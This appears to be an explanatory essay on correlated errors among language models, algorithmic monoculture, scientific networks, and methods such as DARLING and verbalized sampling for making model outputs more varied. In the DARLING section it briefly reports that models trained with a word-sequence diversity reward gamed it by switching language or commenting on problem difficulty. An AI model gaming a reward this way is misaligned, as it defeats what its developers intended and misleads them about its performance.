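The size of the problem depends on how often different models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this with multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with answers from 71 models and the other from 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42.3% on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33% and 12.7% of the time.

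More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. According to the researchers' regression for the first leaderboard, two models of average accuracy agree on about 60% of the questions both get wrong, and two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points.

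Random choice is a weak baseline, however. Some wrong options are tempting, so people who get a question wrong would probably also agree more often than chance. A mistake in the answer key could also increase agreement, because accurate models would then agree on a right answer that is marked wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, translated correlated errors into a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven companies answered 1,000 questions from each of three data sets. In two of them, MNLI and SNLI, the task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it was to choose between two hypotheses. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, then

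$$\text{effective votes} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

On MNLI the correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 · 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

| Data set | Effective votes | Majority if independent | Actual majority | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | about 94% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
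| SNLI | 2.35 | about 92% | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | about 96% | 88.7% | 91.2% |

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the MNLI questions, while independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if they were independent.

Human annotators had 5.79 effective votes on MNLI, which suggests that people's errors are less correlated than the models'. But this comparison favours people, because the human majority defines the right answer, so a majority of annotators can never be counted as wrong. Some of the models' errors may also be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

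Voting also failed in a study of legal knowledge, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. However, a user would need to know beforehand which model was best in order to choose it.

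These are short questions with fixed answers, and the results may not hold for research reports. The format seems to matter. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared two versions of the same difficult science questions. In the multiple-choice version, at least one model was right on almost every question. When models had to write their own answers, they all failed on some questions, so choosing among their answers could not have helped there. One likely reason is that some model will usually pick the right option from a short list by chance. An agent that writes a report has no such list, so a consideration that no model comes up with will be missing from every report.

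### Two firms and one ranking

Correlation does harm in Condorcet's model, where people combine their verdicts, but it can also do harm when each person acts alone. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed this for two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked applicant still available.

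Suppose one of three applicants is excellent and worth 10 to a firm, while the other two are worth nothing. A human evaluator ranks the excellent applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. For the algorithm, the figures are 70%, 15% and 15%. The expected results are:

| Choice of ranking | Value to each firm | Chance that someone hires the excellent applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | 4.40 each | 88% |
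| One firm uses the algorithm | 5.05 for that firm, 4.05 for the other | 91% |
| Both use the algorithm | 4.25 each | 85% |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, both do worse than they did with their own less accurate evaluators. If the algorithm wrongly ranks an excellent applicant last, neither firm hires that person. With separate evaluators, the second firm makes its own assessment of an applicant the first overlooked.

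Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen whenever two conditions hold. The first is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings put different applicants first, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its own second choice. The second firm then does better on average by using a new ranking than by taking the second choice from a shared one. The other condition is that the second firm does better when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking, because better applicants remain.

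The proof compares four expected values. Let $U_A$ and $U_H$ be the value to the firm that hires first when it uses the algorithm or a human evaluator. For the firm that hires second, let $U_{AH}$ be its value when the first firm used the algorithm and it uses its own evaluator, and define $U_{AA}$ and $U_{HH}$ in the same way. Kleinberg and Raghavan start with an algorithm as accurate as the evaluators and improve it until a firm whose rival uses it is indifferent between the two:

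$$U_A + U_{AA} = U_H + U_{AH}$$

The left side is also the total value when both firms use the algorithm. With two human evaluators, the total is $U_H + U_{HH}$, which is larger because the second condition makes $U_{HH}$ larger than $U_{AH}$. If the algorithm becomes slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers it, but the total remains lower than with two human evaluators.

### How large is the loss?

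The loss occurs only when the algorithm is moderately better than the evaluators. In the example above, both firms adopt it and end up worse off if it ranks the excellent applicant first between about 67% and 76% of the time. Above 76%, they gain by sharing it.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples also show small losses. In one with three applicants, the total was about 4% lower with the algorithm. In another with three firms, each firm's expected value was 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. The result also depends on the kind of ranking error. Under one standard error model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. Under another, with 15 applicants, the second firm can do better with the shared ranking than with an equally accurate independent one.

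Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when firms choose their sources of advice selfishly, the total value is at least half of what the best combination of choices would achieve, for any number of firms and sources. (Jon Kleinberg wrote the original paper with Raghavan.) In the example above, the best combination has one firm use the algorithm, and the loss is only about 7%. They conclude that monoculture is "not that bad", although a loss of up to half would still be serious.

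The limit on the loss assumes that every source is more likely to rank any two applicants correctly than incorrectly. If sources can violate this assumption without restriction, the loss has no limit. A shared algorithm with random errors is therefore much less dangerous than one that systematically undervalues a certain kind of applicant.

The models also assume that firms follow their rankings mechanically. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that total value can improve greatly when firms take into account that their rivals see the same scores. Similarly, an analyst who knows that colleagues use the same agent could spend time on whatever it tends to leave out.

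Unlike firms competing to hire the same person, two analysts can both use the same argument, so neither loses anything when the other makes it first. But a reader of both reports can be more likely to miss an important consideration when the analysts rely on the same agent. If two analysts working independently each find the consideration 60% of the time, at least one of them finds it 84% of the time. If both rely on the same output from an agent that finds it 70% of the time, each report is more likely to include it, but the reader's chance of seeing it falls to 70%.

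### When scientists share results

Agreement can also stop people from collecting the evidence that would correct it. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science, modelled this with scientists who choose between an old treatment and a new one. Everyone knows how well the old treatment works, and using it provides no information about the new one. Each scientist uses whichever treatment seems better and updates their beliefs from the results.

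In an example from Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), four researchers give the new treatment a 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% chance of being better. It really is better, but only the last two researchers test it, and both get mildly discouraging results. Such a result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Everyone who hears both results updates by

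$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^2$$

Even the most optimistic researcher's confidence in the new treatment falls from 66% to 46%. All four researchers now use the old treatment, so they get no further evidence and never discover the mistake. If the optimist had known only one of the two results, their confidence would have fallen only to about 56%, and they would have tested the new treatment again.

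Zollman then simulated groups that differed in whose results each researcher could see. Groups where each researcher saw only two neighbours' results took longer to settle on a treatment, but chose the better one more often than groups where everyone saw all the results. In the fully connected groups, a run of misleading results reached everyone at once.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), a reply by Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, narrowed this conclusion considerably. In Zollman's model, the new treatment succeeded 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. When they raised the new treatment's success rate to 51% in groups of six, the advantage of limited communication fell to about two percentage points, and at 53% or more it practically vanished. It also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, fully connected groups found the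 better treatment 99.12% of the time and took an average of 20 rounds, while sparsely connected groups always found it but took an average of 1,977.

According to Rosenstock and colleagues, limited communication helps only with hard problems, where the options differ only slightly and data are scarce. Even then, they argue, it would be better to collect more data or to have some researchers keep testing the option that looks worse. But they accept Zollman's more general result that a group benefits if its members disagree for a while before settling on an answer.

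An experiment with groups of language models suggests that such disagreement must affect the models' beliefs as well as their writing. In *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026), temporary dissent helped groups of GPT-4o-mini, but it helped groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the models also revised their beliefs.

### The ulcer example

Zollman later illustrated the danger with research on peptic ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, but his method couldn't detect the relevant kind. On the usual account, Palmer's paper persuaded researchers to abandon the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered the bacterium that causes most ulcers.

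In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) checked this account against 162 papers on the causes of ulcers published from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contained the word "acid" or a related term. Researchers had apparently lost interest in the bacterial theory before Palmer published. The search covered only English-language papers in one database, but the finding removes the best-known historical example of Zollman's mechanism. Radomski and colleagues doubt that another will be easy to find, because misleading results usually start controversies and seldom settle them.

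Zollman's mechanism therefore remains a possibility without a clear historical case. It also requires that nobody learns about an option unless someone tries it, which isn't true of an agent that reads existing studies. But decisions based on the agent's reports can meet that condition. Suppose fifty cities consult agents that all advise against a congestion charge because of the same disappointing early trial. If every city follows the advice, no new trial will show whether the first was unlucky. If the agents all wrongly recommended a charge, the cities would at least collect data that could expose the mistake.

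### The case for convergence

Disagreement can also do harm. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that the mechanisms that keep scientists' approaches varied can delay agreement on a successful theory. While cities debate whether an effective charge works, their residents keep breathing polluted air.

Shared standards can also remove errors, as post-training does when it eliminates wrong answers. If every agent has to check its figures against official data, reports will become more alike because fewer will contain invented numbers. A common error may also be easier to correct than many different ones, since a developer who discovers it can fix it for every user.

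Common standards also make results comparable. If thirty cities measure traffic on the same streets, at the same hours and for the same period before and after introducing a charge, researchers can combine the results and detect small effects. They may learn very little from the thirty studies together if each city invents its own measure. Common standards can even help people disagree productively, because they can argue about the charge instead of the measurements.

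People who would otherwise write weak reports probably benefit most. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, less creative writers gained the most from a model's ideas. For a small town with one overworked planner, the only realistic alternative to an agent's report may be a worse one.

Even under the jury theorem, a shared source can be more reliable than a group of independent analysts. Eleven independent analysts who are each right 60% of the time reach a correct majority about 75% of the time, so a single agent that is right 80% of the time is more reliable than their majority. Many decision-makers also never see eleven reports, and someone who reads only one benefits from any improvement in its accuracy, however similar it is to the reports other people read.

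### When narrowing does harm

Narrowing therefore does the most harm on open questions, where evidence is still coming in or the answer depends on values. For example, while a charge's long-term effect on shops remains uncertain, a neglected hypothesis may turn out to be right. An agent that leaves it out of every report makes it less likely that anyone will investigate it.

Shared errors do the most damage when people have no independent way to catch them. If two agents misstate the revenue from a charge, anyone can compare the figure with the city's accounts. But if both overlook people without a bus service, the accounts won't reveal the omission, and a third agent may overlook them too.

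The harm grows when readers count reports as independent. Suppose a minister thinks a charge is equally likely to succeed or fail, then receives five reports that all predict success, each from a source that is right 70% of the time. If the five are independent, the probability of success rises to

$$\frac{0.7^5}{0.7^5 + 0.3^5} \approx 0.986$$

If all five repeat one agent's conclusion, it should rise only to 0.70. A minister who mistakes the second case for the first may cancel a pilot that could have tested the prediction. Telling the minister which agent and sources each analyst used would make this mistake less likely, but it wouldn't restore the considerations that all five reports left out.

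## Training and prompting for variety

A reward for quality alone reinforces whichever answer scores highest, even when a different answer is nearly as good. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, a method that rewards variety as well as quality. In experiments on chat, creative writing and mathematics, the models' answers improved without becoming less varied.

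### A reward for being different

During DARLING's training, the model answers each prompt eight times. A classifier, trained on human judgments, decides for every pair of answers whether the two mean the same. An answer's distinctness is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning, and the reward is

$$\text{reward}_i = \text{quality}_i \times \frac{\text{number of other answers that differ from answer } i}{n-1}$$

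where *n* is the number of answers. Suppose a model writes four short reports on the congestion charge, and the classifier judges three reports about traffic to be alike and one about fairness to be different. The last two columns show each report's lead over the group average, which determines whether training makes it more or less likely.

| Report | Quality | Distinctness | Reward | Lead on quality alone | Lead with DARLING |
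|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, first | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0.30 | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| Traffic, second | 0.8 | 1/3 | 0.27 | +0.05 | −0.08 |
| Traffic, third | 0.7 | 1/3 | 0.23 | −0.05 | −0.12 |
| Fairness | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | −0.15 | +0.25 |

Training on quality alone would make the fairness report rarer, while DARLING makes it more common. But the fairness report would still get the highest reward if its quality were only 0.31, so the method can also favour a weak answer because it is unusual. If all four reports were about traffic, each would have a distinctness of zero and none would gain an advantage. Like DR Tulu's changing rubric, DARLING can only strengthen a framing that the model already produces sometimes.

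Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 chat prompts, with a reward model to score quality. They also removed a step from the usual training method, which divides each answer's lead by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Their separate test of this step shows how much it matters:

| Reward | Division step | Quality (AlpacaEval win rate) | Distinct answers per prompt |
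|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Quality only | Kept | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| Quality only | Removed | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| Quality × distinctness | Kept | 51.6% | 3.35 |
| Quality × distinctness | Removed | 55.2% | 5.49 |

Training on quality alone removed more than half of the distinct answers, while DARLING kept them. But much of DARLING's lead in quality over ordinary training came from removing the division step, since the lead shrank from 6.4 points to 2.6 when both methods left it out. On a separate set of difficult prompts, DARLING won 31.1% of comparisons and ordinary training won 33.9%, although the margins of error overlap.

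The definition of variety also matters. When the researchers rewarded unusual four-word sequences instead of different meanings, the model gave only 3.59 distinct answers per prompt. In mathematics, models often exploited this reward by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was.

The count of distinct answers is a favorable test for DARLING, because the benchmark's classifier and the classifier in the reward were trained on the same human judgments. The answers in training were also at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. Two long reports can share a framing but differ in their evidence, which a single label of "same" or "different" can't represent.

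### From one model to many users

DARLING changes how a model answers a single request, so different users can get different answers to the same question. Li and colleagues asked a larger Llama model four times where to shop for a leather wallet. Before training, it recommended Amazon every time. Afterwards, it recommended Bellroy twice and Fossil and Coach once each.

The gain in variety may be much smaller across several developers' models than within each one. Suppose four research agents have equal numbers of users, and each uses only one framing of the congestion charge, different from the other three. If every developer then rewards variety, and each agent spreads its reports evenly over the same five framings, the effective number of framings rises from one to five within each agent, but only from four to five across all users. If the agents had all started with the same framing, it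 would have risen from one to five across all users too. In both cases, the agents still don't produce any framing outside those five.

A shared classifier could make this problem worse. If it classifies a report about fairness and a report about traffic as equivalent because both recommend a charge, no developer who uses it will reward the difference. Li and colleagues compared each answer only with the same model's other answers. It might help to also compare it with other agents' answers or with a collection of human reports.

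More variety isn't always an improvement either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' outputs vary more than the data they should match, and that fine-tuning can bring outputs closer to the data whether they vary too much or too little. This qualifies the Olmo 3 results, in which fine-tuning removed most of the variety. The effect of fine-tuning depends on the model and the examples, so training an agent on varied human reports could in principle help it match their variety.

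### A diversity score inside a research agent

*AgentDisCo* (Jin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applied a diversity score to an actual research agent. One part of the agent lists the points a report should cover and writes search queries for each. Another reads the results and drafts an outline. These two parts alternate until the outline is good enough, and then a third writes the report.

A scoring prompt rates the planned points and queries from 0 to 10 for diversity. A high score requires different perspectives, such as those of users, experts, policymakers and the market. It also requires little repetition and a mix of facts, analysis, comparison and advice.

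However, the diversity score was only for display and didn't guide the system's automatic improvement. Jin and colleagues had Claude Code revise the search process over many rounds and instructed it to target only "search coverage". The coverage score mainly reflects whether the searches return relevant pages, although it also penalises searches whose results repeat one another.

Search coverage rose from 62.5 to 82.1 out of 100 over 20 rounds, while the score on DeepResearch Bench rose from 51.4 to 52.1. Jin and colleagues tested the final reports for quality and citations but didn't compare them with one another, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reports became more varied.

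Other parts of the design could make reports more alike. For any topic, the outline prompt suggests the same dimensions, including history, regulation, economics, stakeholders and risks, and generally asks for at least seven to ten main sections. The system also records which searches worked well and can show them to the model when the same question comes up again, so repeated reports may start from similar searches.

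Even if developers did train on the diversity score, reports could still be alike, because the score measures variety within one plan. A hundred reports on the congestion charge could all earn full marks by covering drivers, transport economists, the city council and local shops, and all leave out people who have no bus service.

### Do raters prefer familiar text?

DARLING counteracts a loss of variety without explaining it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute part of the loss to typicality bias, a tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text. They model the reward for answer *y* as

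$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{base}}(y)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness, $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the probability that the base model would write it, and α is the strength of the bias. In the earlier formula for reward training, where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model, this reward gives

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

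Suppose a base model frames the congestion charge in terms of traffic 50% of the time, fairness 30% and air quality 20%, with one possible report for each framing and all three equally good. If α equals β, then γ is 2 and the shares become 66%, 24% and 11%. If α is three times β, they become 87%, 11% and 2%. The bias can therefore narrow the range of answers even when none is better than another.

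Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful, with α estimated at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. The estimates support the direction of the effect more than its size, because they use the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, so some of the preference may be reasonable.

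Research agents often learn from judge models instead of human raters, and these judges may not acquire the same bias. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of small models through post-training, having them write short stories and judge them. The models' stories became more predictable, by 7% to 9% in one family and about 24% in the other, but their judgments of which story was better barely changed. No model became even one percentage point more likely to choose the more predictable story, although the data can't rule out a change of about five points for the most different pairs.

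This is compatible with the debate study, in which all six evaluators preferred common arguments, because a common argument can appear in unpredictable wording. One of the two base models also slightly favoured predictable stories before post-training.

The same experiment suggests that adding originality to a rubric could reward nonsense. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked which text was more creative, one trained judge chose a story's words in random order over the story itself 87% of the time. Every judge passed this test when asked which text was better. Larger judges may be more reliable, but a developer would still need to check them for this problem.

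### Asking for several answers at once

If a trained model retains the base model's variety but usually gives one typical answer, a prompt may be able to recover that variety. In verbalized sampling, the user asks a model for several answers, such as five, with a probability for each, and can specify that each probability should be below 10%. Zhang and colleagues found that this made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those requested one at a time. On a poetry task with Tulu 3, an open model, the method retained 66.8% of the base model's variety after preference training, compared with 23.8% for ordinary prompts.

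The basic prompt lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models. Versions that had the model reason first or answer over several turns improved quality in larger models. On short questions with many right answers, nearly all answers remained correct.

It's less clear whether asking for probabilities matters. When people rated how different two jokes were on a scale from 1 to 4, jokes from ordinary prompts scored 1.83, those from a plain request for five jokes 2.93, and those from verbalized sampling 3.01. The gap between the plain request and verbalized sampling was wider for poems, at 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from asking for probabilities. When GPT-4o listed up to 100 answers to simple questions, it covered 92.8% of the possible answers with a plain request and 87.2% when the same prompt also asked for probabilities. For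 a smaller Llama model, coverage rose from 92.4% to 93.8% when the prompt asked for them.

A varied list doesn't guarantee that users get different reports. Suppose a hundred analysts each receive the same five framings of the congestion charge. If they choose evenly, the effective number of framings is five. If 80 of them take the framing with the highest probability and the other 20 split evenly among the remaining four, the effective number is about 2.2. A program could choose at random instead, but an analyst who needs one good report has little reason to accept a framing that seems second best.

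The method may also draw a similar range of answers from every model. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude to name US states with probabilities, the result closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of web text. Models from different developers learn from much of the same web text, so they may all give its common views and miss its rare ones. In the debate study, the five models were simply asked for variety, and their combined essays still missed about a quarter of the human arguments.

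Varied answers can still be useful training data. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 competition mathematics problems with each type of prompt, then trained smaller models on them. The smaller models averaged 30.6% accuracy after training on problems from ordinary prompts and 37.5% after training on problems from the best version of verbalized sampling. This gives developers a practical reason to preserve variety in model-written data, though mathematics problems are easier to check than analytical reports.

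### Two assistants instead of one

How an assistant helps may also matter. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) had people write two short essays, one argumentative and one creative. Some worked without AI, some with either Claude or ChatGPT, and some with both. When people had both, each assistant had its own role; for argumentative essays, one raised counterarguments and the other commented on logic and evidence. The assistants gave brief feedback instead of writing the essay.

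To compare ideas, the researchers used a model to extract three to five key points from each essay, then measured how similar these points were across writers.

| Help | Similarity of ideas | Gain in quality over no AI (1–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.735 | – |
| One general assistant | 0.748 | 0.33 |
| Two specialised assistants | 0.737 | 0.23 |

One assistant made ideas significantly more alike than no AI did, while two assistants made almost no difference. But the direct comparison between one assistant and two was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.065). Essay quality didn't differ significantly between these two groups, but people with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused.

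Some people with one assistant used Claude and others used ChatGPT, so using models from two companies wasn't enough to prevent the narrowing. Giving each person both models, or giving the models different roles, may have helped, but the experiment changed both at once. If everyone used the same two roles, writers might also all adopt the objections that the first assistant always raises.

Only 247 of the 419 recruits passed the attention check and wrote two usable essays. Each essay took about five minutes. An analyst who spends a day with an agent's report might rely on it more, or have more time to disagree with it.

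### Rubrics that users or institutions set

An agent would have a reason to write different reports for different users if those users applied different criteria. A shared 12-point rubric set a minimum overlap of 0.43 between two 20-point reports. If two users had different 12-point rubrics with only six points in common, the minimum would be 6/34, or 0.18.

Users can write such rubrics with some help. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lets people define their own criteria and uses a model to score their writing against them, explain the scores and suggest revisions. In experiments with 48 people revising texts and 36 writing rubrics, the tool improved both the texts and the rubrics more than simpler forms of feedback did. Six more people used the whole process on kinds of writing they chose themselves.

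Bai and colleagues designed the tool for people's own writing, not for long reports by research agents. They measured quality and users' sense of control, but not variety between users. The tool also checks everyone's criteria against the same rubric for good rubrics. This helps people who would otherwise write vague criteria, but it could make their rubrics more alike.

The closest case for long reports is MyScholarQA, a research agent described in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026). It infers a researcher's knowledge, methods, audience and positions from their papers, then adapts its reports to this profile. Users can correct or switch off any part of the profile. This gives them some control over a report's content, but not over the criteria used to score it.

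Other systems personalise the evaluation without letting users write it. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) infers a rubric for each user from their preferences. *Personalized Deep Research* (2026) scores reports for how well they suit the user but also, like other benchmarks, for comprehensiveness and readability. The rubrics that Lv and colleagues trained on expert preferences differ by question, not by user.

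Institutions could also supply their own standards. *RubricAtlas* (2026) draws 8,160 yes-or-no criteria from 3,079 Chinese financial reports by 64 institutions and uses them to evaluate research agents. But it pools the reports and keeps the requirements that recur, so an approach used by only one institution is likely to be left out. A separate rubric for each institution would better preserve such differences, at least where the institution has published enough reports.

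Personal rubrics, like leading questions, risk making reports vary between users while showing each user only one side. A minister who wants a congestion charge could write criteria that reward arguments for it. A rubric could reduce this risk by requiring the strongest opposing case without specifying what it is.

None of these projects measured whether user-set rubrics make long reports more varied. To find out, researchers could ask planning departments in several cities to write their own rubrics for a report on congestion charges before seeing any agent's work. One agent would write and revise reports under each department's rubric, and an equal number under a single common rubric. Experts who didn't know which rubric applied would check the quality, and the researchers would compare framings, sources and conclusions across the reports. Repeated runs under the same rubric would show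 how much of the variety was due to chance.
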